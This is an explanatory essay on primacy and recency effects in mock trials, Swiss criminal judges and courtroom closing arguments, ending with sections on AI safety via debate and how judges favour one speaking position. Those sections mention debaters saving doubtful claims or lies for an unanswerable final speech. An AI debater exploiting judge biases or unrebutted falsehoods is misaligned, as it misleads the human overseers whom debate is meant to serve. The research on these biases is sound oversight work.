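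Simon's group asked people to rate pieces of evidence in short, unrelated stories, such as how likely it was that an eyewitness had identified the right person. The same people then read a criminal case with the same kinds of evidence and rated it before and after giving a verdict. Their ratings showed a *coherence shift*: people who convicted came to find the incriminating evidence stronger than they had in the stories and the exculpatory evidence weaker, while people who acquitted shifted the opposite way. About half the participants convicted and half acquitted, yet nearly all rated their confidence at the top of the scale or one point below it.

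Carbone found the same coherence shifts in 306 mock jurors, with the order of the evidence randomised. Jurors' leanings partway through the case also affected how they judged later ambiguous evidence, as a primacy effect would require. Asking jurors to justify their decisions, or to play devil's advocate with each piece of evidence, did not reduce the shifts. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by Tetlock's work on impressions, that having to justify a decision helps people resist their first view. Working public defenders showed no coherence shifts in a second study, so lawyers may be less prone to them than jurors.

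If the first side's evidence makes a juror lean its way, the second side's evidence will look weaker to her than it is, and the first side will gain. But she may still be undecided when the last evidence arrives. That evidence has her full attention, is the easiest to remember and can settle the question. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, point out that a search for coherence is compatible with both outcomes, because a juror who decides late can reinterpret the early evidence to match. A coherence shift, in which jurors reinterpret evidence to fit the side they favor, therefore doesn't show which side gains from the order.

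### The order of the sides and the order of the witnesses

Each party chooses the order of its own witnesses, regardless of which party opens the trial. A juror who gives most weight to whatever came last will be most influenced by the final witness of the side that presents last, so that side may lose some of its advantage if it ends on its weakest witness.

In *Order of Presentation at Trial*, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) had two people play the opposing parties and present their arguments aloud. The researchers varied which side went first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. According to Engel and colleagues, there was a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions.

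Pennington (1982; not the Pennington who worked with Hastie), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that such simulations did not follow courtroom procedure closely enough. Pennington kept the structure of a rape trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Mock jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest incriminating witnesses, and the incriminating parts of their testimony, came first.

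In Enescu and Kuhn's (2012) account of the same experiment, jurors acquitted more often when the strongest defence witnesses came first and the prosecution's followed immediately. When a night's recess separated the two sides, the effect reversed and jurors convicted more often. Pennington attributed this reversal to jurors no longer remembering the first arguments as well as the last. Judgments in Miller and Campbell's vaporizer case also shifted towards recency after a longer interval. But forgetting doesn't explain why Pennington's jurors favoured the first side when there was no recess.

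In *Finishing Strong*, Costabile and Klein (2005) had mock jurors hear a critical piece of incriminating evidence from either the first witness or the last. Those who heard it last convicted more often, and jurors' verdicts followed the evidence they remembered best. In the persuasion experiments, how well people remembered arguments was a poor guide to their opinions, but memory may matter more in a trial, because a verdict can depend on one fact, and a juror who has forgotten it can't use it. The experiment shows where a party should put its best evidence, but not whether that party should speak first.

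Hastie and his co-author found that the order of evidence within a side also matters. They arranged each side's evidence either in the order of the events or in an order that made the story hard to follow. Each side won more verdicts when its own evidence followed the order of the events. A lawyer can arrange evidence this way whether she speaks first or last.

### Provisional verdicts and discussions during the trial

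In 1938 Weld and Roff read out eleven witness statements from a real trial and asked listeners to rate the defendant's guilt after each one. They tried four of the possible orders and found a recency effect in each. Thirty-three of the 50 listeners thought the defendant guilty after hearing only the charge. Changing the order of the evidence can't remove that advantage for the prosecution, because a trial has to begin with an accusation.

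Stone (1969), in *A Primacy Effect in Decision-Making by Jurors*, used a similar procedure but found the opposite, a clear advantage for the side presented first. His mock jurors read one side's case, marked a tentative verdict, read the other side's case, marked another verdict, and then heard a forceful closing speech for the prosecution. He varied only which case they read first. Because the prosecution had the last word in both orders, his result concerns who should open when the closing speaker is fixed.

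The disagreement may have arisen because Stone's jurors felt bound by the verdict they had marked, as people in the Yale experiments felt bound by a public statement. Alternatively, the prosecution's closing speech, which came after both cases, may have hidden any recency effect between them.

Some American courts let jurors discuss a civil case among themselves before the trial ends. Lawyers had worried that jurors who talked after hearing only the plaintiff would commit to the plaintiff's side. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes an experiment in which Kerr and Jung (2018) tested this with mock juries that reached a verdict together. The case was an age-discrimination lawsuit, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Only some of the juries could talk between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's.

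Discussion before the final deliberations changed the share of verdicts for the plaintiff by 26.5 percentage points. Juries that had talked gave more weight to the evidence they heard afterward. Kerr and Jung think jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and spent their final deliberations on the rest.

Kerr and Jung varied whether each side's strong evidence came early or late, and found that discussion among jurors helped the side whose strong evidence came late. The plaintiff always presented its case first, so this is not an order effect between the two sides. Discussion need not help the defence. If a plaintiff's witness makes a damaging admission early in the trial, the defence's best evidence comes before the discussion, which may then hurt the defence.

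This could explain why experiments in real courts found no bias. *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Arizona trials to allow or forbid such discussions. Judges agreed with the juries' verdicts equally often in both groups. If discussion helps the defence in some trials and the plaintiff in others, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual verdicts change. Agreement with the judge is also a rather crude measure.

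### A theft from a company safe

Engel and colleagues varied both the order of the evidence and whether jurors gave a provisional verdict. Their case was about Hans H., an employee accused of taking €5,200 from his company's safe. Eight people could open the safe, and its clock recorded that it was opened at 19:14. A technician was "at least 99%" sure that he had seen Hans hurrying out of the office at about that time. But a manager had met Hans, who was wearing different clothes, at a school at 20:00, and the drive there took 45 to 50 minutes. Participants saw each piece of evidence once, with a sentence or two of argument from the lawyers, and could not go back to it.

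In the first experiment, 221 people read either all the incriminating evidence first or incriminating and exculpating evidence in alternation. Participants on average put the probability of guilt at 54 per cent when the incriminating evidence came first and 64 per cent when the evidence alternated. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* gives the conviction rates from the version published in 2020 as 32 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. The difference in probability was significant, but the difference in verdicts was not (p = 0.21). Engel and colleagues had no group that read the exculpating evidence first, so this experiment does not give a net recency score.

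The second experiment added that group and had 332 participants. Midway through, about half of them had to say which way they were leaning and were told that their answer was not binding.

| Order of the evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Convicted, if asked halfway | Convicted, if not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exculpating last | 61% | 33% | 28% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% | 41% |
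| Exculpating first, incriminating last | 12% | 58% | 55% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least likely to convict at the end. The prosecution's net recency score is 58 − 33 = +25 points among those who gave a leaning and 55 − 28 = +27 among those who did not. Each score has a standard error of about 9 points, but the combined difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

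Participants did show coherence shifts, rating the evidence after the verdict about half a point closer to their decision, on an eleven-point scale, than they had rated similar evidence in unrelated stories. The shift was about the same size in every order, so people bent the evidence to fit the conclusion they reached at the end. The shift is a weak guide to how they decided, because they gave the second rating after the verdict and may have been defending their decision.

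The interim question did not change the order effect, whereas in the experiment with homeopathy supporters, recency appeared only when people gave a rating between the two texts. One possible reason is that Hans's case came in separate pieces. People who receive evidence one item at a time may update their opinion as they go, so a question halfway through has little further effect.

Engel and colleagues think that participants noticed the bias in what they had read so far and corrected for it. To produce recency, they must have overcorrected, since a perfect correction would have made judgments the same in every order. Luchins's readers also overcorrected when he warned them about first impressions. The belief-adjustment model would predict the same recency without deliberate correction.

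Participants who had leaned towards guilt also put the final probability of guilt 24 points higher than those who had leaned towards innocence, after allowing for the order. The early leaning may not have caused this difference, because the study did not assign people to lean either way. Someone who is generally quick to suspect people would probably lean towards guilt halfway through and still suspect Hans at the end.

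The exculpating-first order has a further problem, because much of the defence evidence answers the prosecution's evidence. An alibi for 20:00 has less force for a reader who doesn't yet know how strongly the other evidence points to the accused. Engel and colleagues adjusted the texts so that the reversed order made sense, but the alibi may still have been weaker when it came early. If so, part of the +27 comes from the defence evidence depending on what precedes it. The mixed order has less of this problem, and its results also point towards recency in both experiments.

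### Swiss criminal judges

Experiments with students and online participants leave open whether professionals behave the same way. Enescu and Kuhn made a twenty-minute film of an invented trial and sent it to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. Only 208 (about 11 per cent) replied, and 207 of them gave a verdict. Roughly half were lay judges without legal training.

The defendant was accused of injuring a motorcyclist in a road accident and driving away. A forensic expert testified that paint on the car and the motorcycle very probably matched. A friend of the defendant gave him an alibi, saying they had breakfast together every day at that time. A teacher who did not know the defendant testified to seeing a car of a different colour. The judges saw the three witnesses in one of the six possible orders.

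Kuhn and Enescu (2007), in *Sentencing*, give the verdicts for each order. Only 36 judges convicted. The table groups the orders by the position of each witness.

| Witness | Convictions when heard first | When heard second | When heard last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (prosecution) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 10 of 76 (13%) | 11 of 57 (19%) |
| Friend with the alibi (defence) | 6 of 59 (10%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 18 of 73 (25%) |
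| Teacher as eyewitness (defence) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 14 of 56 (25%) | 7 of 77 (9%) |

Enescu and Kuhn concluded that there was a recency effect because judges convicted less often when the teacher came last (p = 0.04). The friend's alibi, by contrast, seemed to help most when it came first (p = 0.09), and the expert's position had no significant effect. If order made no difference, three such tests would still produce at least one result as strong as the teacher's about 11 per cent of the time.

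The result also depends heavily on one group of 35 judges, who heard the friend, then the expert, then the teacher. None of them convicted, which lowers the conviction rate both when the friend came first and when the teacher came last. Without this group, judges convicted in 7 of 42 cases (17 per cent) when the teacher came last, close to the 20 per cent when he came first.

Of the judges who heard the prosecution's only witness before both defence witnesses, 20 per cent convicted, compared with 19 per cent of those who heard him after them. The prosecution's net recency score was therefore −1, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the true score could be anywhere between roughly −15 and +13. A score as large as Engel and colleagues' +27 seems unlikely for these judges, but the evidence against their defendant was also weaker, and when five out of six judges acquit, order has less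 room to raise the number of acquittals.

Kuhn and Enescu argue that the respondents represent Swiss judges in general because they matched the whole group in region and other characteristics. The 11 per cent who replied may still have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in psychology. Judges at the same court all received the same version of the film, to keep them from discovering the other orders, so colleagues with similar habits were likely to end up in the same group.

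The judges' ratings of the witnesses matched their verdicts. Judges who convicted rated the expert as more damaging and both defence witnesses as weaker than judges who acquitted did. Professional experience apparently doesn't prevent this kind of coherence. But the judges rated the witnesses only once, after deciding, so their ratings alone can't show whether their opinions of the witnesses determined the verdict or resulted from it.

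### Which conditions go with primacy and which with recency

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single feature separates the two results cleanly.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weld and Roff | Four orders of eleven statements, with a rating after each | Recency |
| Stone | Which side came first, before a fixed closing speech | Primacy |
| Walker and colleagues | Order of the sides, and of strong and weak arguments | Recency in three of four conditions |
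| Pennington | Order of witnesses and testimony | Primacy, but recency after an overnight recess |
| Costabile and Klein | Position of one incriminating piece of evidence | Recency |
| Kerr and Jung | Discussion between the two cases | More weight for evidence after the discussion |
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | Order of incriminating and exculpating evidence | Recency, +25 to +27 points |
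| Enescu and Kuhn | Six orders of three witnesses | Recency for one witness, none between the sides |
| Qiao and Lagnado, first experiment | Order of the sides, and how often people rated guilt | Recency only with a rating after each piece |

People who judge repeatedly during a case show recency more often than not. Qiao and Lagnado cite two further experiments, by Anderson in 1959 and Furnham in 1986, in which people judged guilt repeatedly and the later evidence had more influence. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found that people who assessed guilt after each piece of evidence always showed recency, while those who assessed it only at the end did so only if they had received background information. Stone's experiment is the main exception, and one of the few in which people marked a verdict rather than a probability between the two sides. Engel and colleagues also asked for a verdict, but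 explicitly made it provisional, and found no sign that this helped the first side.

Recency can occur without a rating, however, since Engel and colleagues found about as much of it among people who did not say which way they were leaning. But Qiao and Lagnado found none when participants judged each side's case as a whole. The results may differ because readers received Hans's case one item at a time, whereas the whole-case group in Qiao and Lagnado's experiment could see all of a side's evidence together. People who can look back and forth between four pieces of evidence have less need to adjust their opinion after each one.

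The evidence about breaks between the two sides is thinner. In Pennington's experiment, a recess turned primacy into recency. In Carbone's third experiment, however, jurors who acquitted showed slightly larger coherence shifts if they had to wait for the defence's case than if they read it immediately after the prosecution's (p = 0.09). A delay may therefore weaken the memory of the first side while giving the leaning it created more time to become fixed. These effects would oppose each other, and neither experiment is strong enough to show how large each one is.

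Chester Insko suggested that watching witnesses produces recency, while reading about them produces primacy. Kuhn, Enescu, Capus and colleagues (2008) point out in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?* that Costabile and Klein found recency with written material. Engel and colleagues did too. Both findings make Insko's distinction doubtful.

Enescu and Kuhn give another reason why trials should differ from Asch's experiments on impressions. His subjects judged a stranger's lasting character, whereas a court has to reconstruct one event, so early information about character should matter less. If they are right, primacy should be stronger in cases that depend on whether a witness is an honest person than in cases that depend on a timetable. Pennington's rape trial might be of the first kind, and the theft from the safe is fairly clearly of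 the second, but the two cases also differ in almost everything else, so comparing them hardly tests the idea.

The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. An estimated probability of guilt can move by five points without changing the verdict, so experiments that count only verdicts need more participants to find the same effect. In Engel and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave both, and their probability estimates showed a significant order effect but their verdicts did not.

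### What mock trials leave out

No court would let researchers reverse the order of prosecution and defence in a real criminal trial, so there is no counterbalanced evidence from real verdicts. The Arizona researchers could randomise whether jurors were allowed to discuss the case because either rule was acceptable. Kerr and Jung argue that making mock trials more realistic has rarely changed their results. That may be true in general, but some of the features that mock trials lack directly affect whether the first or last side has the advantage.

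A real trial may last for weeks. By the closing speeches, jurors have heard most of the evidence several times, from witnesses, under cross-examination and in the lawyers' summaries. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition could cancel out an order effect in the closing arguments. Hans's judges, by contrast, saw everything once, in less than an hour.

Most mock jurors also decide alone. Deliberation might correct an order effect, since other jurors can remind a juror of evidence they have forgotten from the first side. It might also enlarge the effect. Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently has a 45 per cent chance of favouring conviction if the prosecution speaks first and a 55 per cent chance if it speaks last. The chance that at least seven favour conviction when deliberation starts is 26 per cent in the first case and 53 per cent in the second. If juries usually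 follow their initial majority, a ten-point effect on individuals becomes an effect of about 27 points on verdicts.

This calculation assumes that jurors don't influence one another before the vote and that discussion follows the majority. Kerr and Jung's juries did deliberate, and if their explanation is right, a group can neglect some of the evidence because its members think they have already dealt with it. Discussion may not, then, restore the balance between early and late evidence.

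In these experiments, Engel and colleagues attached the same arguments to each piece of evidence in every order. This isolates the effect of position but gives the last speaker no chance to reply to the other side, so the results probably understate the advantage of speaking last in court.

### What legal writers conclude about the prosecution

In 1968 Lawson was concerned about criminal trials in which the prosecution speaks both first and last. As Temple Law School recounts, he thought that one could predict "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" that primacy effects influence jurors, and he asked whether this imbalance frustrates the jury's deliberations. Most later mock trials suggest a recency advantage instead, but his concern about fairness still applies because a side that speaks both first and last gains from either effect.

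Lawson also noted that warnings about first impressions had had some success in reducing primacy. In a trial of this kind, a warning could fail if it overcorrects and shifts the advantage to the last speaker, as Luchins's did, because the prosecution also speaks last.

In experiments by Engel and colleagues, the side heard last gained an advantage. In American federal courts the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument, whereas in Germany the defendant has the last word. Engel and colleagues recommend the German rule because the law regards a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. They are less worried about judges who form a provisional view, because they think people correct for it. They caution against overinterpreting their results, some of which were only weakly significant.

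Their evidence supports the recommendation less directly than it seems to. Engel and Glöckner had calculated that, given the evidence in the version they used, the probability that Hans was guilty was more than 99.9 per cent. Putting the exculpating evidence last raised the acquittal rate from 45 to 72 per cent among people who gave no leaning, but on that calculation the additional acquittals were mistaken. To find out whether the German rule prevents mistaken convictions, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with evidence that does not justify a conviction.

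Kuhn, Enescu, Capus and colleagues suggest that, to respect the presumption of innocence, Swiss law should let the accused choose the order in which the court hears the evidence, except where one piece makes sense only after another. Their own results show how hard that choice might be. In hindsight, the best order for the defendant in the film was the friend first and the teacher last, since no judge convicted him in that version. A defendant who had heard only that courts give more weight to the evidence they hear last would not have guessed that his alibi might work better at the start.

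The argument for letting the defence speak last is weaker when the court is deciding on a sentence. In *The Last Word in Court*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) argued that the usual order, with the defence last, puts the defence at a hidden disadvantage. As Enescu and Kuhn explain the finding, the sentence depended on the number the prosecutor first proposed, because the defence built its own case around it. An early number that pulls later ones towards it is called an *anchor*. Imhoff and Nickolaus replied that nobody had tested the assumption that the first of two anchors has more influence than the second, and that the last number might have the advantage instead. If Englich and colleagues are right, speaking last could help a defendant when the court decides on guilt but harm him when it decides on the sentence.

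## The last speaker's chance to reply, and debate formats that remove it

The last speaker in a real trial or a live debate can rebut the whole opposing case, and the opponent has no turn left to respond. The side heard last in Engel and colleagues' mock trials could not do this. The last speaker's *reply advantage* comes from the rules, so it would exist even if order had no effect on listeners' memory or attention. Whoever runs the debate can reduce it by changing the rules.

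### Counting the replies

Suppose the two advocates in the main-street debate speak three times each. In a *sequential debate*, A speaks first in every round, and B sees her speech before giving his own. B can reply to all three of A's speeches, but A can reply only to B's first two, because the debate ends after his third. In a *simultaneous debate*, both write each round's speech without seeing the other's, so each can reply only to the other's first two speeches.

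| Three-round format | Speeches A can attack | Speeches B can attack | Speeches nobody can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, A opens each round | 2 | 3 | B's last |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 2 | The last speech of each side |

In a sequential debate of n rounds, the first speaker, A, can reply to n − 1 of B's speeches, while B can reply to all n of A's. B has the only reply in a one-round debate, and ten replies to A's nine in a ten-round debate. More rounds make the count more even, but B still gives the last speech, which A cannot answer. If B uses a doubtful statistic in it, the audience hears no objection.

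Replying last also lets B choose his arguments to suit A's. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes this advantage in a mathematical model of two AI systems arguing before a judge. In a much simpler invented example, A and B make one argument each, about either deliveries to the shops or air quality. B does well if he rebuts A on her subject and badly if he argues about the other one. The table shows the audience's final support for A.

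| | B argues about deliveries | B argues about air quality |
|---|---|---|
| A argues about deliveries | 30 | 70 |
| A argues about air quality | 70 | 30 |

If B speaks last, he picks the same subject as A, and support for A ends at 30. If A speaks last, she avoids B's subject and ends at 70. The net recency score is +40, although the order of a given pair of arguments makes no difference to these listeners. If both must choose at the same time, each can only guess, and random choices give A an average of 50.

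The general rule, with φ(x, y) for the support A ends up with when she argues x and B argues y, is

max over x of min over y of φ(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of φ(x, y)

The left side is the most A can secure if she commits first, and the right side is what she gets if B commits first and she responds. A skilled debater in this kind of contest therefore never does worse by speaking last. She does no better either if each side has one argument that is best whatever the other argues.

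Kovařík and Carey also found that the last speaker's advantage disappears in a long enough debate. In their model, debaters reveal one fact per turn and the judge updates her belief perfectly. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, either can reveal them all alone, so it doesn't matter who goes last. Few real debates are that thorough. The model also leaves out lies, on the grounds that an opponent could expose them and the judge could then check. But nobody can expose a lie told in the final speech, so the model probably understates how much the last turn helps a dishonest speaker.

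### Closing arguments in court

Most American criminal courts let the prosecution give its main closing argument, then hear the defence, and then allow the prosecution a short rebuttal. The defence can respond to the main closing but not to the rebuttal. According to Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, lawyers usually justify this order by arguing that the party with the burden of proof should get the last chance to convince the jury, especially when it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Another justification is that a convicted defendant can appeal if the prosecutor's last speech breaks the rules, but the prosecution has no such remedy if the defence speaks last and breaks them.

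Mitchell objects that criminal procedure otherwise gives its formal advantages to the defendant, to protect innocent people even though this leads to some mistaken acquittals. On this view the heavy burden of proof is deliberate, and letting the prosecution reply last to make up for it defeats the purpose. He also doubts that courts have thought much about the question. One American court dismissed the objection in 1823 without analysis, and the few later courts to consider it were similarly brief.

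The exceptions he lists show how much the rule depends on the burden of proof. In California, neither side had a burden of proof when the jury chose between penalties, and the defence spoke last. Florida gave the last argument to defendants who offered no evidence except their own testimony. Minnesota once let the defendant speak last in every case, but later changed its law so that the prosecution could reply. In 2020 a member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the committee that considers changes to the federal rules and asked it to abolish the prosecution's rebuttal.

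Nobody knows how many verdicts the rebuttal changes, so even if the burden of proof is a reason to help the prosecution, a legislature can't tell whether the rebuttal helps it too little or too much. Comparing conviction rates before and after Minnesota's change might give a rough estimate, if nothing else that affects verdicts changed at about the same time.

### Language models that speak second

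AI safety researchers face the same question about speaking order. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, to help a human judge choose well on questions too hard to settle alone. If the rules favour the system that speaks second, the judge may choose its answer because of the speaking order rather than because the answer is right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested for such an advantage in debates between language models. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The debaters argued over 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

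The four models formed six pairings. Each pair debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, which made 290 sequential debates per pairing. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them on average, and between about 128 and 162 in 95 per cent of such experiments. In five of the six pairings the second debater won well over 162. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76 per cent of the debates overall, so position could change the winner in fewer of them.

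If the second debater wins 162 of 290 debates (56 per cent), the average debater wins 56 per cent when speaking last and 44 per cent when speaking first, a net recency score of +12 points. The score in the five pairings was therefore higher than +12.

The judge's own leanings limited how often the second debaters could win. Each question came up in 12 sequential debates, and on average the judge chose the same stance in 85.9 per cent of them, whoever was defending it. If the second debaters had argued each side of a question equally often, they could have won at most 50 + 14.1 = 64 per cent of the debates across all the pairings, or about 186 of 290.

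However, the first and second debaters probably did not argue each side equally often. Before each sequential debate, the opening model read a description of an invented judge whose opinions clashed with the model's own beliefs, and then chose a side. It often chose the side that the invented judge would like, so the second debater often got the side that the models had originally believed in. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the invented character. If the real judge mostly shared the debaters' original beliefs, the second debater was often arguing for the side the judge already preferred. If this happened in 60 per cent of debates and the judge always chose its preferred side, the second debater would win 174 of 290 without any reply advantage.

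Changing which model opened did not solve this problem, because the new opener then chose its side. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's own beliefs, so we can't tell how much of the second debater's advantage came from replying and how much from having the easier side. They also could not swap the two debaters' speeches in the transcript, since the second debater's speeches answer the first's and would make no sense if placed before them. A cleaner experiment would assign the sides at random and have each model defend both sides, speaking first and speaking second. The judge was a single language model, so the experiment does not show whether people would react the same way.

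Debates between people give some further evidence, with a similar weakness. On the website debate.org, users argued for or against a proposition in rounds and an audience voted on the winner. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, report that the side that spoke last won the audience's vote in 67.5 per cent of 6,058 debates. The side arguing against the proposition, which usually spoke last, won 55 to 63 per cent of debates, depending on their length, and may have had the easier task.

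To separate these influences, Liu and colleagues drew a sample in which each side spoke last equally often and the last speaker won the audience vote half the time. They asked GPT-3.5 to judge the debates. In one version of the test, it chose the side in favour in 389 of 642 debates (61 per cent) when that side spoke last and in 215 of 642 (33 per cent) when it spoke first, a score of about +27 points. The model therefore favoured the last speaker more than the audience did. But each debate took place in only one order, so the score combines the reply advantage with any preference for the latest text. The models date from 2023, and Liu and colleagues warn that newer ones may not have the same biases.

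*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) is the main evidence on the other side. It compared sequential with simultaneous debates and reported no significant difference between the formats. It acknowledged that the second speaker might have an advantage, but concluded that the asymmetry is unimportant.

That conclusion is too strong if the comparison concerned how often the judge picked the correct answer. Suppose that the debater with the correct answer wins 70 per cent of debates when speaking last and 50 per cent when speaking first, and speaks last half the time. The judge is then right 60 per cent of the time. If she is equally accurate in simultaneous debates, the formats look identical, although speaking last raises that debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Equal accuracy shows that speaking in turn doesn't harm the judge's decisions on average,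 which matters for supervising AI systems, but it doesn't show that the order is fair to the debaters.

The reply advantage also depends on an audience that decides after the last speech. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong and two weaker language models discuss a question in turn, and the majority's answer wins, with no separate judge. When the strong model spoke first, it had much more influence than when it spoke last, and the group's final answers were more accurate. The weaker models can adopt the strong model's answer if they read it before they speak, but if it speaks last, they have already taken a position. The disadvantage of speaking last was smaller when the gap in strength between the models was larger.

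### What the remedies cost

Simultaneous rounds remove the reply advantage most directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues chose them for this reason in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), citing their own earlier result for sequential debates. The drawback is that more speeches go unanswered. In a three-round debate, two of the six speeches get no reply, compared with one in a sequential debate. In a two-round simultaneous debate, two of the four get no reply. Both advocates can therefore save a false claim for a speech that won't be answered, whereas in a sequential debate only the last speaker can. Opening speeches also tend to engage less with each other, because each debater has to guess what the other will argue.

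Even when the debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads one speech before the other. She may therefore still lean towards the first or last for the reasons that apply to fixed texts, and language models may favour an argument because of its place in the transcript. Showing the transcript in both orders can deal with this, but only if the speeches within a round don't answer each other. Carro and colleagues did this for the simultaneous debates in their 2025 experiments, so those debates needed 24 judgments per question, compared with 12 for the sequential debates.

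A model judge can read a debate in each order with no memory of the other reading. If it picks the same side both times, its choice did not depend on the order. If it picks a different side, the debate was close enough for order to settle it, and the researcher can record half a win for each side. This works for comparing debaters over many questions, but a decision on a single question would still have to be reached some other way. Averaging also does not correct for a judge that leans towards one stance before the debate begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same stance in 84.5 per cent of its judgments even when the debates were simultaneous and it saw both orders.

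In a sequential debate, an extra rebuttal for the first speaker gives both sides the same number of replies. If A speaks a fourth time after B's third speech, each can attack three of the other's speeches. But A then has four turns to B's three, and A rather than B gets the last word, which the other side cannot answer. The American prosecutor's rebuttal has the same effect. A chairman could forbid new points in the extra speech, but someone would have to decide what counts as new.

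An extra rebuttal may also matter less than one would expect. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one language model propose a solution to a problem in logic, mathematics or programming and a second model, the critic, assess it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, either immediately or after further rebuttals from both sides. They scored the judge from 0 to 1 on how well it separated correct solutions from wrong ones. Across eight combinations of models and subjects, the rebuttals raised the score in four and lowered it in four, and the largest change was a fall of 0.05. However, the critic had already replied once in every version and was free to agree with the solution, so the result doesn't show that a committed opponent gains nothing from the last word.

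Assigning the order at random is the simplest remedy, since it needs no extra speeches or judgments and works for spoken debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) combined it with simultaneous writing. Each model wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then replied to the opening speeches. The judge read all four speeches with the debaters in random order.

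Choosing the speaking order at random is fair to the advocates, but the order can still change individual listeners' decisions. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, and that whoever speaks first persuades 60 per cent of listeners while the other speaker persuades the rest. If a coin decides the order, each advocate can expect ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50 per cent. Yet support for A is 60 per cent in one order and 40 per cent in the other, so at least 20 per cent of listeners would have decided differently in the other order. The true share could be much larger, because listeners who always side with the first speaker and those who always side with the last partly cancel out in the totals.

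| Kind of listener | Fewest swayed by order | Most swayed by order |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with A in either order | 40% | 0% |
| Sides with B in either order | 40% | 0% |
| Sides with whoever speaks first | 20% | 60% |
| Sides with whoever speaks last | 0% | 40% |

In both columns, A gets 60 per cent when she speaks first and 40 per cent when she speaks last. The minimum is always the absolute value of the net recency score, which is −20 here, so the minimum is 20.

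It also matters whether the order is drawn once for the whole audience or separately for each person. If a thousand people read the debate online and the website picks an order at random for each reader, A ends up with about 500 supporters. If they all sit in one hall, a single coin toss gives her either 600 or 400, so the toss decides a majority vote. It can decide a jury's verdict in the same way. Random order would favour neither side over many trials, but a defendant who lost the toss would still be at a disadvantage.

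Choosing at random who argues first doesn't necessarily lead to better answers either. In Kovařík and Carey's model of this format, a debater loses nothing by proposing any answer between the judge's final beliefs in the two orders. If the judge would end up at 30 in one order and 70 in the other, the debaters could defend any answer in between, even one far from the truth.

When the aim is to compare debaters, alternating who opens evens out the effect of speaking order more reliably than tossing a coin. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-o3 ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats, on a chess-style rating based on wins and losses. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two weakest debaters, swapped places between formats. A judge's preference for the second debater can therefore decide many individual debates without changing the overall ranking much.

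The same person can't reliably judge a debate in both orders. If she reads A and then B, and later reads B and then A, she brings to the second reading an opinion formed in the first. She may also repeat her earlier answer to be consistent. Researchers therefore have to assign different people to each order. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues went further and had each human judge read only one debate, so that one debate could not influence how she judged the next. Comparing the groups can show how many decisions the order changes on balance, but not what any one judge would have decided if the other side had gone first.

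## Rival AI advocates before human and machine judges

AI debate is a method for letting people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. The judge's verdict can also be used as a reward to train the debaters. If the verdict depends on which system argued first, training will reward some answers merely because of when they were presented.

### Detective stories in a fixed order

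Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read and judge one AI debate about one of four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The participants had not read the story and had to work out who was guilty from six short speeches, in which the models took turns describing the events, then arguing, then rebutting each other. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for the right answer.

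People chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second, a net recency score of −22 points. In most of the debates, the researchers had made one side use jargon, padding, faulty reasoning or constant references to its opening facts. In the four debates without such changes, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75 per cent and 32 per cent, a score of about −43.

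These figures are not strong evidence of primacy, because each story appeared in only one order. In two of the stories the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and in the other two the innocent suspect's accuser did, so the 63 per cent and the 41 per cent come from different stories. The table shows how often people were right about each story, among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

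| Story | Side that always spoke first | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | True | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | True | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | False | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | False | 29% |

The table could look like this without any order effect if the first two stories were easier. The last two stories had the same order but differ by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order. Even if order made no difference, the two easiest stories would both have the true side first by chance one time in six, since there are six ways to choose two stories out of four.

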